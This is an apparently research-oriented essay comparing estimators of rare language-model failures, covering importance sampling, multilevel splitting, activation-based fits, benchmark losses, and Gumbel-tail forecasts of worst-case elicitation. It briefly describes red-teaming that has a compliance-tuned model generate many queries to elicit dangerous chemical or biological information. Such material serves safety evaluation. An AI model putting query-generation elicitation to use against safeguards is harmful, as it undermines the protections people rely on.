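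Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this by scoring the whole input at once. It makes A(x) proportional to D(x) × exp(ℓ(x)/T), where ℓ(x) is the target's logit on input x. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the possible inputs. At each step it picks a random position, uses the gradient there to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to A in the long run. Wu and Hilton run 32 walks in parallel, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and record the next 2,048.

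The weights require the constant that makes the probabilities in A add up to 1, and MHIS estimates this constant from the same recorded inputs. Substituting it into the reweighting formula gives

estimate = (sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over recorded failures) / (sum of exp(−ℓ(x)/T) over all recorded inputs).

(The pseudocode in the paper prints the weight upside down, but the formula in its text is right.)

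In this form, the estimate would be exactly 1 if every recorded input were a failure, so the walks have to visit ordinary inputs as well. The gap between the logits of failures and ordinary inputs grows as the event gets rarer. With equal numbers of each and a temperature of 1, an estimate of one in 100,000 requires a gap of roughly 12, and one in a billion requires roughly 21. Walks that stay near the failures raise the estimate. Wu and Hilton report that the choice of method for estimating the constant made little difference and that most of the error came from other steps, so this effect may matter only for events rarer than those in their benchmark.

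### Zero estimates as failures of search

Both samplers return zero if they never draw a failure. With n independent draws, this happens with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, or about exp(−nh). This probability is negligible when the expected number of hits, nh, is above ten or so, and close to 1 when nh is well below 1.

Suppose that the search gets harder as events get rarer, but much more slowly than brute-force sampling does, so that the hit rate is the square root of q. With 65,536 draws, the results would be:

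| Probability q | Hit rate | Expected hits | Chance of a zero estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 66 | practically nil |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 6.6 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 32,000 | 2.1 | 13% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.66 | 52% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 0.066 | 94% |

A tester who could sample only down to one in 100 million would see almost no zeros and might conclude that the sampler was safe to use at one in 10 billion, where half of its estimates would be zero. The nonzero estimates would tend to be too high. If the weights are equal, a single hit at one in a trillion gives an estimate about 15 times too high. If the tester left out the zeros, the estimates would seem to drift upward as failures became rarer, even though more of them were collapsing to zero.

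In this example, the expected number of hits falls steadily long before the zeros appear, so a tester who records hits has some warning. MHIS gives less warning because the steps of a walk resemble one another, so its 65,536 recorded inputs provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. If none of its 32 walks reaches a failure, the estimate is zero. The hit rate also may not fall smoothly, for instance when the sampler misses a whole region of failures.

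Wu and Hilton stress that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an input that causes the failure. In their extreme example, a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search would find an input that produces a given hash, so an importance sampler would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the hash as random, however, easily gives an estimate of one in 2²⁵⁶. An estimator can avoid this problem by making the search easier or by not searching.

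### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting makes the search easier by dividing it into stages. It needs a score S(x) that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, and a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with a failure occurring when the score reaches L_K. Then

q = Pr[S ≥ L₁] × Pr[S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁] × … × Pr[S ≥ L_K given S ≥ L_(K−1)].

Splitting can break a one-in-a-billion event into nine stages that each have a probability of one in ten, which is easy to estimate by counting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) explains that the method is called adaptive multilevel splitting or subset simulation when it chooses its levels as it runs.

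Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, analyse the following procedure, here in its simplest form:

1. Draw n inputs from D. These are the "particles".
2. Find the particle with the lowest score and make that score the new level.
3. Replace the particle with a fresh draw from D, on the condition that its score is above the level.
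4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every particle has reached the failure threshold.

If this takes J replacements, the estimate is (1 − 1/n)ᴶ, because each replacement removes the bottom 1/n of the remaining distribution. With n = 1,000 particles, a probability of one in a billion takes about 20,700 replacements. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any number of particles, even when the procedure replaces several at a time. When n is large, replacing one at a time gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation.

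For large n, the relative variance is about ln(1/q)/n. The number of replacements, J, behaves like a Poisson count with a mean of n × ln(1/q), so its variance is also about n × ln(1/q). The logarithm of the estimate is roughly −J/n, so the logarithm's variance is about n × ln(1/q)/n², which is ln(1/q)/n. Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011) used this connection to the Poisson distribution in *Simulation and estimation of extreme quantiles and extreme probabilities* to work out the exact distribution of such estimates.

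With 1,000 particles, the relative error rises from 11% at one in 100,000 to 14% at one in a billion. Brute-force error grows 100-fold over the same range. Reaching 10% error at one in a billion takes about 45,000 draws across all stages, compared with 100 billion for brute force.

These figures assume that step 3 can draw a random input with a score above a given level, which is usually impossible. Bréhier and colleagues call the assumption "a severe limitation" and treat their results as the best performance the method could reach. In practice, the algorithm copies a surviving particle and makes many small random changes to it, rejecting any that take it below the level. If it makes too few changes, the new particle is nearly a duplicate. The population then has less variety than its size suggests, and the estimate can be biased. This error can build up with each extra level, so the bias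 may grow with rarity even though the ideal variance hardly does.

The score matters at least as much. Suppose it rises reliably for the first three powers of ten and then stops giving guidance, as it might if the failure depends on an exact password. Getting from one in 1,000 to one in a billion is then a blind search with odds of one in a million. In an adaptive version, the particles would stall below the threshold, and the tester would eventually have to stop the run with no estimate at all, rather than an estimate of zero.

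*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried to replace hand-made scores with ones learned from examples. It represents each input as a list of numbers inside a neural network and scores it by how close it lies to known failures. On images of handwritten digits, this reduced the average absolute error 400- to 500-fold compared with a traditional version, which consistently overestimated. The score that worked best for digits did worse on Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model that checks conversations for unsafe content. Another score matched the reference probabilities to within 2.6% on average, but the references were uncertain by about 28%, and the tests assumed that at least one user in 1,000 was hostile. So the choice of score matters, but the language model result is not evidence about accuracy at one in a billion.

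Wang and colleagues' method for language models also needs a correction, because splitting estimates the probability of a high score, which is not quite the probability of a failure. They multiply the estimate by precision (the share of high-scoring inputs that are failures) and divide it by recall (the share of failures that score highly), measuring both on labelled examples. A failure that nobody has seen has no examples for measuring recall, and a correction taken from more common failures would be another extrapolation.

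### Fitting a distribution

The alternative to searching is to fit a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and estimate the probability of the failure from its tail. Wu and Hilton call this activation extrapolation, because the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output are called activations. Their simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), runs the model on 65,536 random inputs and records the target's logit minus the highest logit each time. The model outputs the target when this difference reaches zero. GLD calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the differences, assumes that they follow a Gaussian (the bell curve), and calculates the probability that a value drawn from that Gaussian is zero or higher.

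How much does a small mistake in σ matter? Let z be the distance from the mean to zero, in standard deviations. Far out in the tail of a Gaussian, the probability falls roughly like exp(−z²/2), so

ln q ≈ −z²/2.

If the estimated standard deviation is too large by a small fraction d, the estimated distance is z/(1 + d), and

ln(estimate) ≈ −z²/(2(1 + d)²) ≈ (1 − 2d) × ln q.

Subtracting ln q from both sides and converting to base 10 gives the signed log error:

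log₁₀(estimate/q) ≈ 2d × log₁₀(1/q).

Overestimating σ by 5% therefore gives an error of about +0.5 at one in 100,000 and +0.9 at one in a billion, so the estimate goes from about three times too high to about eight times too high. This approximation leaves out a slowly changing factor. The exact errors are +0.39 and +0.75, rising to +1.02 at one in a trillion. Underestimating σ produces a similar drift downward.

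A tester would hope for a trend like this, because it is almost a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of q, rising by about 0.09 with each tenfold step, with hardly any noise. With 65,536 samples from a true Gaussian, chance alone would put the estimate of σ off by about 0.3%, which adds only 0.05 to the error at one in a billion. More samples would reduce this noise but not the bias.

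The trend is much worse if the curve has the wrong shape. Suppose the differences follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and tails that fall off exponentially. A Gaussian with the correct mean and standard deviation would then underestimate the failure probability by about nine powers of ten when the true value is one in 100,000, 20 at one in 10 million and 36 at one in a billion. The error grows faster as failures get rarer, so a straight line through the first two points would underestimate the third by more than four powers of ten.

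The version of GLD in the benchmark would hide part of this problem. Instead of the plain Gaussian tail, it outputs

exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and Wu and Hilton fit the four constants a, b, c and ε to the known reference probabilities. Like their correction of the other estimators, this can remove the error trend. If σ were 5% too large for every token, a slightly larger a would cancel the error.

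### Recombining samples

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes weaker assumptions about shape. It uses the 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits in the final step:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activations for each.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance and different directions are uncorrelated.
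3. Find the point closest to the average at which the model would output the target token. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest way for the target to appear.
4. Split each recorded set of activations into a part **a** that lies along the direction of that point and a part **b** that contains everything else.
5. Combine every **a** with every **b**, and output the share of these n² artificial samples that produce the target.

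QLD avoids checking every combination individually because, for any given **b**, the values of **a** that work form a single interval. The algorithm sorts the values of **a** once, then looks up how many fall inside the interval for each **b**.

The recombination helps only if both parts contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton consider a simple case where **a** and **b** are independent Gaussian numbers. If the target appears when **a** + **b** is large enough, QLD needs about q^(−1/2) samples to produce a nonzero estimate reliably. If it appears when **a** + 2**b** is large enough, QLD needs about q^(−5/9), and if it depends only on **a**, QLD needs about 1/q, the same as brute force. When q is one in a billion, these come to roughly 32,000, 100,000 and a billion samples, so the budget of 65,536 is enough only for the first case. QLD can therefore return zero too, and its smallest possible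 nonzero estimate with this budget is 1/n², or about one in 4.3 billion.

QLD's other problem is that it assumes **a** and **b** are independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, and uncorrelated quantities can still be extreme at the same time. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme in one input in 10,000. QLD would then estimate a probability of one in 100 million. If **b** is extreme in a tenth of the cases where **a** is, the true probability is one in 100,000, and QLD's estimate is 1,000 times too low. If the two are almost never extreme together, the estimate is too high. In theory the bias could go in either direction, although the measured errors are mostly overestimates.

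The bias should usually grow with rarity, because rarer failures tend to need more extreme combinations, and the samples contain fewer real examples of these. More samples do not remove the bias. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD a much larger budget, its loss fell but levelled off above that of the importance samplers. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because errors from an uneven split should disappear with enough samples.

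### Splitting under a fitted distribution

Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), by Parulekar and Liu, combines a fitted distribution with a search. Changing a few words can alter a model's output abruptly, which makes text awkward to search in small steps. Activations are continuous numbers, so GA-AMLS searches among them instead:

1. Record the activations for 65,536 random inputs and whiten them.
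2. Describe each whitened number by a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian.
3. Start with 2,000 particles taken from the recorded activations. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens.
4. Set the next level so that the top 40% of particles survive, or at zero if that is lower, and multiply the running estimate by the share that survive.
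5. Refill the population with copies of the survivors.
6. Move each copy 900 times. Each proposed move goes slightly toward activations that are likelier under the fitted distribution, plus some random noise. The algorithm rejects moves that fall below the level, and rejects some others so that the particles follow the fitted distribution above it.
7. Return to step 4 until the level reaches zero, where the target becomes the model's output.

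Since at least 40% of the particles survive each round, the estimate can never be zero. A target at one in 100,000 takes about 13 rounds, and one at one in a billion takes about 23. If the moves worked perfectly, the relative error from chance would rise from about 10% to 13%, or from 0.04 to 0.06 on the log scale. This fits the small differences that Parulekar and Liu found between repeated runs. The much larger errors from one token to another must have another cause.

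The most likely source of error is the fitted distribution. Ideal splitting gives the right answer on average for the distribution it samples from, but after the first round GA-AMLS samples from the fitted distribution instead of the model's real activations. The choice of tail can greatly change the estimate. A draw from a standard Gaussian exceeds six about once in a billion times, while a draw from a standard Student-t with five degrees of freedom does so about nine times in 10,000.

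Parulekar and Liu varied the tail for 12 targets on each of three input distributions, using the two-layer model. For random hexadecimal text, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low was 0% with three degrees of freedom, 8% with the standard five, 50% with ten and 92% with a Gaussian. Estimates for the other two distributions, Python tokens and English words, were much less sensitive to the tail. Twelve targets is a small sample (8% is one target), but the difference between 0% and 92% is too large to attribute to chance. Five degrees of freedom worked fairly well on these models, but because estimates can be this sensitive to the tail, it may not work as well on others.

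GA-AMLS also treats the 512 whitened numbers as independent. Letting them share a heavy tail, so that several become extreme together, removed the one bad underestimate for hexadecimal text. GA-AMLS could also overestimate, because its search may reach activations that no actual input could produce and count them towards the event's probability. Like QLD's estimates, its estimates can therefore be too high or too low, and the error should grow with distance from the activations used for the fit.

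The table shows the patterns to expect between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and what would happen if the search or the samples ran out:

| Estimator | Error from chance | Bias | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force sampling | Grows 100-fold | None | Mostly zeros once q is well below 1/n |
| ITGIS | Grows as hits become scarce | None on average, but typical estimates are too low when combinations of tokens matter | Abrupt zeros once the hit rate falls below about 1/n |
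| MHIS | Grows as hits become scarce, faster if the walks move slowly | Upward if the walks rarely visit ordinary inputs | Abrupt zeros when no walk reaches a failure |
| Splitting, ideal case | Grows about 1.3-fold | None | None |
| Splitting in practice | Grows somewhat faster | May build up from level to level | Stalls if the score stops giving guidance |
| GLD, plain Gaussian | Very small | Grows steadily if the spread is wrong, and ever faster if the shape is wrong | No zeros, but estimates can be many powers of ten too low |
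| QLD | Small until the artificial samples run out | Up or down, usually growing | Zeros below about 1/n², or earlier if one part dominates |
| GA-AMLS | Grows about 1.3-fold if the moves work well | Up or down, growing as the fitted tail departs from the real one | No zeros, but estimates can be over 1,000 times too low |

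## What happens between one in 100,000 and one in a billion?

Theory doesn't tell us how large these errors are in practice or, for some estimators, even whether the estimates are too high or too low. The most detailed measurements come from Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where the rare event is a small transformer picking one particular token. Wu and Hilton ranked the importance samplers first, but Parulekar and Liu later ran the same samplers on the benchmark and ranked them last. The two teams scored the estimates differently, and the scoring method also affects how accuracy seems to change with rarity.

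### Averages over the whole range

Wu and Hilton found that both importance samplers, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which recombines recorded activations. QLD in turn beat GLD, which fits a Gaussian to the difference between two logits. GLD barely improved on the best constant guess. Wu and Hilton scored all of these methods after rescaling their outputs to fit the known answers.

ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS ignores when it scores each token separately. The uncorrected outputs show the same crossover. In Parulekar and Liu's results, ITGIS's average loss rises from 225 on the one-layer model to 443 on two layers and 707 on four, while MHIS's goes from 456 to 453 to 380. Which method did better also depended on the type of input. For example, MHIS did better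 on random hexadecimal text, and ITGIS did much better on Spanish word pieces.

ARC had hoped that methods based on a model's internal activations would perform best, but Hilton told his audience that "currently black-box methods are kind of in the lead", meaning methods that do not use the model's internals. He admitted that the label is loose, since the importance samplers use gradients and QLD uses only the final layer.

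According to Hilton, the team first tried to model the logits as Gaussian, but a curve fitted to the bulk of the data did not describe the tails. The useful part of that attempt was splitting the activations into two parts, which became QLD. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), describes two more attempts to use Gaussians. The first replaced one of QLD's two parts with a fitted Gaussian, so that the estimate could be above zero even when no artificial sample came close to producing the target, but it did worse than ordinary QLD. The second tracked the spread and correlations of the activations through the network, and it also performed poorly. Wu attributes the poor performance to activations that are far from Gaussian, especially when the inputs come from a small set of possibilities.

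Tracking distributions in this way works much better on simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimated how often a number inside a wide, untrained network with random weights exceeds a threshold. Once the event was too rare for the sampling budget, the best method was to calculate the shape of the distribution, including its skewness, without drawing samples. Estimating the same features from samples came second, and fitting a Gaussian to samples came third. Always answering zero came fourth, ahead of brute-force sampling, whose rare hits produce estimates that are far too high. A better description of the tail therefore does help, but it is difficult to find one that fits a trained language model.

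The gap between QLD and the importance samplers in Wu and Hilton's results is probably somewhat too wide, because the published QLD code had a bug, which Parulekar and Liu found. The code searches for the closest point at which the model would output the target, and it wrongly rejected some valid points. Fixing this improved QLD's scores, but QLD is still limited by the independence assumption, even with many more samples.

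### Losses in five bands of rarity

Parulekar and Liu's five bands show how the losses of QLD and their own estimator, GA-AMLS, change from common targets to rare ones, which the overall averages don't show. The table gives the bands as probabilities instead of reference hits. The scores use Parulekar and Liu's roughly symmetric loss on uncorrected outputs, and lower is better.

| Reference probability | QLD, 1 layer | GA-AMLS, 1 layer | QLD, 2 layers | GA-AMLS, 2 layers | QLD, 4 layers | GA-AMLS, 4 layers |
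|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 to 10,000 in a billion | 14.4 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 89.2 | 9.9 | 30.7 |
| 47 to 470 in a billion | 34.3 | 20.7 | 36.1 | 28.4 | 33.5 | 20.5 |
| 12 to 47 in a billion | 72.8 | 16.2 | 50.6 | 20.7 | 44.7 | 12.3 |
| 4.7 to 12 in a billion | 96.1 | 18.6 | 76.0 | 17.4 | 71.6 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 to 4.7 in a billion | 138.6 | 18.2 | 108.0 | 18.5 | 95.3 | 18.6 |

QLD's loss rises at every step on all three models and ends seven to ten times higher than it began. On the one-layer model, it rises from 14.4 to 138.6. QLD would get the first loss if every estimate in the band were 83 times too high, and the second if every estimate were about 5,000 times too high. The worst targets raise these averages, so QLD's typical error is smaller.

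A second set of scores gives a better idea of the typical error. Parulekar and Liu report QLD's average score under a loss nearly identical to the Itakura–Saito loss, which is close to ln(estimate/q) − 1 for a large overestimate. The average therefore reflects the average error on a log scale. On the one-layer model, excluding hexadecimal text, the scores for the other seven input distributions range from 3.8 on English words to 6.2 on Python variable names. If underestimates are rare, QLD's estimates are typically about 120 times too high on English words and 1,300 times too high on Python variable names.

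Parulekar and Liu show in scatter plots that QLD's overestimates are largest for the rarest targets. They suspect that a few activations with unusually large values still affect the data after whitening, which would make QLD combine extreme parts from different samples more often than the model does.

GA-AMLS has a very different pattern. Its loss stays between 13 and 21 on the one-layer model, and on the two-layer model it falls from 89.2 for the most common targets to 18.5 for the rarest. At least part of this apparent improvement on rarer events probably comes from the loss rather than from better estimates.

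This loss penalizes an underestimate most when the estimate is zero. That maximum penalty falls from about 730–3,400 in the most common band to 33–69 in the rarest. GA-AMLS never returns zero, but an estimate a million times too low receives almost the same penalty. If GA-AMLS underestimated 1% of the targets this badly in the most common band, those misses would add about 17 to its average loss. In the rarest band, it would have to underestimate 35% of the targets this badly to add the same amount. The average loss could therefore stay flat even if these bad misses became much more common.

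The high loss of 89.2 could also come from a few dozen near-total misses among the 516 targets in that band. Many of these misses are probably on hexadecimal text, which accounts for 8% of the two-layer targets but 56% of GA-AMLS's total loss on that model. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS's average loss is 19, compared with 52 for QLD.

GA-AMLS has a lower squared log error than QLD on all three models, averaged over all targets, and this score doesn't have the same ceiling. Its estimates in the scatter plots also centre more closely on the true values, so it is probably less biased than QLD on rare targets. It is much less clear whether its accuracy stays constant as events get rarer. A table of signed log errors for each band could show this.

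The mix of rare and common targets also affects which estimator has the lower average loss. Averaged over all two-layer targets, the symmetric loss is about 53 for QLD and 40 for GA-AMLS. Without the targets that have fewer than 20 reference hits, it is 38 for QLD and 45 for GA-AMLS. Parulekar and Liu therefore point to the band between 12 and 47 in a billion, where the references are reasonably precise and GA-AMLS does better on all three models. They do not claim that their method is better across the whole range.

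### A constant guess beats both estimators

QLD and GA-AMLS both do worse, in every band on every model, than answering "one in 10 million" for every target without running the model. This assumes that the targets are spread evenly on a log scale within each band, which gives the constant guess a loss of about 6.7 in the most common band, 0.3, 1.2 and 4.0 in the next three, and 9.7 in the rarest. Its average loss on the one-layer model is about 4.6, compared with 17 for GA-AMLS and 67 for QLD.

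The comparison is somewhat unfair because the guess relies on knowing that the benchmark's targets have probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For an event with a probability of one in a trillion, the guess would be 100,000 times too high. It also can't distinguish likelier targets from less likely ones. Wu and Hilton's corrected scores show that QLD's outputs contain some information about which targets are likelier, but the raw outputs are poor estimates of the probabilities.

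The importance samplers look even worse without a correction. Parulekar and Liu report that ITGIS and MHIS often return zero for the rarest targets. An estimator that always returned zero would have an average symmetric loss of roughly 600 on the four-layer model. ITGIS did no better, with an average of 707.

The correction can explain why ITGIS still does well in Wu and Hilton's ranking. Many of ITGIS's estimates may be far too low without being zero. If an estimator gives 10⁻¹⁵ for one target and 10⁻¹² for a likelier one, the raw loss scores both almost as if they were zero, but the correction can rescale them into the right range. Wu and Hilton's ranking therefore mostly measures whether the estimates are in a sensible order, while Parulekar and Liu's measures whether they are accurate without correction.

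Both are useful, but the uncorrected scores are closer to what a developer would face when assessing one dangerous behaviour. An estimate of zero is at least easy to notice, while a QLD estimate that is 1,000 times too high looks like any other estimate.

### When underestimates cost more

The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS also depends on which errors matter more. The next table uses Parulekar and Liu's scores averaged over the input distributions. The asymmetric loss is nearly the same as Itakura–Saito.

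| Model | QLD, symmetric | GA-AMLS, symmetric | QLD, asymmetric | GA-AMLS, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS wins or roughly ties under the symmetric loss, and QLD clearly wins under the asymmetric one. Parulekar and Liu explain that QLD tends to overestimate, which protects it from the heavy penalties for underestimating. They suggest that QLD may suit a cautious audit of catastrophic risks, while GA-AMLS may suit cases where false alarms are a serious problem.

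That advice seems too favorable to QLD. Its overestimates come from a wrong assumption about the activations, and nothing guarantees that it will also overestimate on another model or kind of input. With the two-layer model, QLD has an asymmetric loss of 14,600 on hexadecimal text and about 5 on Python text ending in a colon, so it must have underestimated some of the hexadecimal targets very badly. Someone who wants a cautious estimate could multiply a less biased one by 100, which at least makes the safety margin explicit.

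The large asymmetric averages are also a poor measure of typical accuracy. The loss of 14,600 is an average over 159 targets, so the total is about 2.3 million. A single near-zero estimate for a target with a probability of one in a million would add about 3 million. One severe underestimate could therefore account for the entire score, and a few could decide which of two estimators ranks higher.

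Changing the weight on rare targets has a smaller effect. When Parulekar and Liu gave a target ten times the weight for each tenfold drop in probability, QLD kept its lead under the asymmetric loss, but the lead narrowed because QLD's overestimates are worst for the rarest events.

### Errors that repeat

In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs, the errors of both QLD and GA-AMLS varied far more between targets than between runs. The spread between targets was wider for GA-AMLS, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 on the log scale, depending on the model and the inputs, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. At the top of GA-AMLS's range, the errors for two equally rare targets could easily differ by a factor of 1,000.

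The repeated runs included 24 targets that GA-AMLS had underestimated especially badly, which Parulekar and Liu picked from the original results before rerunning anything. If bad luck had caused the low estimates, most of the new estimates should have been much closer to the truth, and those for each target should have varied widely. Instead, the repeated estimates clustered tightly.

Such an error could arise in GA-AMLS if its particles move too little to explore the activations that produce the target, or if the distribution that guides them is wrong. Parulekar and Liu checked the movement first. GA-AMLS accepted about 57% of proposed moves, the intended rate, even in runs that ended in severe underestimates. In the runs they examined more closely, a particle's score lost most of its correlation with its earlier values after about 9 to 13 moves, and each stage allows 900. Poor movement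 therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause.

The fitted distribution is a more likely cause, because Parulekar and Liu's test with thinner tails produced many more severe underestimates on hexadecimal text. Wu's remark about inputs drawn from a small set of possibilities may help explain why hexadecimal text is so difficult, since it uses only 16 different characters.

Tests on more common targets gave some warning of this problem. Parulekar and Liu tuned GA-AMLS on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which a modest number of ordinary samples can measure. Versions with a Gaussian typically had about five times the loss of otherwise identical versions with heavier tails. The tuning therefore correctly ruled out the Gaussian, which would have failed badly on rare events, but GA-AMLS still did poorly on hexadecimal text with the chosen settings.

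### Small models and single tokens

All the transformer results come from models with one to four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say nobody has tested whether GA-AMLS has the same bias and spread on modern models. ITGIS gets worse with depth, while QLD improves slightly under the symmetric loss, but we can't tell from three small models whether either trend continues in larger ones.

The restriction to independent input tokens matters most for the importance samplers. ITGIS needs independent tokens by definition, and MHIS relies on them to propose replacements with little compute. GLD and QLD need only activations, so ARC expects they could work on realistic text without changes. GA-AMLS should too, although its fitted distribution might suit realistic text better or worse than it suits random tokens.

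The benchmark's events are also limited to single output tokens, but ARC points out that a formal definition can cover more than it first seems to. For example, a second model could check whether a program written by the first contains a bug, which reduces a long output to a yes or no. An estimator would then have to account for everything the first model might write and for the second model's mistakes, and the benchmark contains nothing comparable.

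The importance samplers might also improve. ARC calls ITGIS and MHIS relatively simple and says that more advanced samplers may have beaten them, but it tried none because it was more interested in methods that use activations. The benchmark's results therefore apply to these samplers, and a better one might not return zeros until probabilities are much lower.

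## How well do forecasts of harmful behaviour hold up at larger scale?

Wu and Hilton's benchmark uses tiny models, random text and single output tokens, whereas a developer wants to know about a full-sized model's whole answers to realistic requests. Several groups have tested forecasts and estimators in settings closer to this, but references take far more compute to produce there, and most of the tests cover only events much more common than one in a billion.

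### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They mainly forecast the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which they call the worst-query risk.

The first step is to turn each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The inner logarithm turns a tiny probability into a moderate number (for one in a million, −ln p is 13.8). The outer logarithm makes ψ go to minus infinity as p approaches 0 and to plus infinity as p approaches 1, so any forecast score converts back into a valid probability.

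The second step is to take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by least squares:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast for the worst of n queries, −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints b with the wrong sign in this last formula.)

Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line in ψ is straight, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast probability is then 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about one in 32,000, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and about one in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000.

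The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which does for maximums roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions, whatever distribution the draws came from. In the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding x is

1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

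where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, this is close to exp(−(x − μ)/β), and the logarithm of that is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues therefore call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three families applies. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Picking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar line. The analogy is suggestive at best. If no query of the kind tested could raise the probability above 10%, for example, the scores would have a ceiling and the extrapolated line would eventually exceed it. The case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

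### Errors by forecast length

To test the method, Jones and colleagues tuned a model to comply with any request and had it write 100,000 queries for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. They then measured how likely two Anthropic chat models from 2024, and their base models, were to answer each query with one fixed sentence containing the information. A model can compute the probability of a fixed sentence in a single pass, so they could check estimates against exact values even when the elicitation probabilities were tiny. They compared the method with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

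The table shows the mean absolute log error, in powers of ten, for forecasts made from 1,000 evaluation queries:

| Queries in the forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.287 | 2.031 |
| 30,000 | 1.215 | 2.279 |
| 50,000 | 1.371 | 2.258 |
| 70,000 | 1.458 | 2.433 |
| 90,000 | 1.206 | 2.512 |

The Gumbel-tail method is clearly better than the log-normal method. As the forecast gets nine times longer, its error grows only from a factor of 19 to a factor of 29 (1.287 to 1.458 in log10 units), while the log-normal method's error grows from a factor of about 107 to one of 325.

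I would be careful with the flatness, though: 

from 50,000 upward, the 100,000 queries are enough for only one evaluation set and one deployment set per piece of information, so the longer forecasts rest on few cases. Jones and colleagues also removed queries that contained the keyword they were looking for, which may have left some of the 19 targets with too few queries for the longest forecasts. A change in the mix of targets could explain why the error falls between 80,000 and 90,000 queries at every evaluation size. With only 100 evaluation queries, it drops from 1.87 to 1.33.

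Some forecasts also miss by much more than the average. Over all settings, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts come within a factor of ten, yet the mean error is about 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28% must be wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average. A developer with a single forecast has no obvious way to know which group it belongs to.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimates 34% of the time and the log-normal method 72%, while an unbiased method would do so about half the time. In a separate experiment on choosing which model should write attack queries, Jones and colleagues say their forecasts are slightly too high and "the overestimate grows with the length of the forecast." A ceiling on the scores would have this effect. If the overestimate grows at a regular rate, a developer could measure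 it on shorter forecasts and correct for it, but the published tables give absolute errors, which don't show the size of the overestimate.

### Full answers and ordinary prompts

A model can give the same information in many ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on full answers. They sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries, or 500 where nonzero results were scarce, and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries predicted the highest share of such answers for any query among 1,000 to 10,000, with a mean log error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest share in the smaller set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47.

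This looks far better than the factor of 19 for fixed sentences, but the two tests are hardly comparable. With 100 answers per query, the smallest nonzero elicitation probability is 1%, so a forecast between 1% and 100% can't be wrong by more than a factor of 100. More usefully, the forecasts correctly predicted the crossing in 75% of cases where every evaluation query stayed below a 50% elicitation probability but some deployment query went above it.

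Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. For full answers, the mean log error was 0.76, and it fell to 0.52 when they averaged the forecasts from many evaluation sets. So a good part of the error comes from which queries happen to be in the evaluation set, as expected when each forecast relies on a line fitted to ten points.

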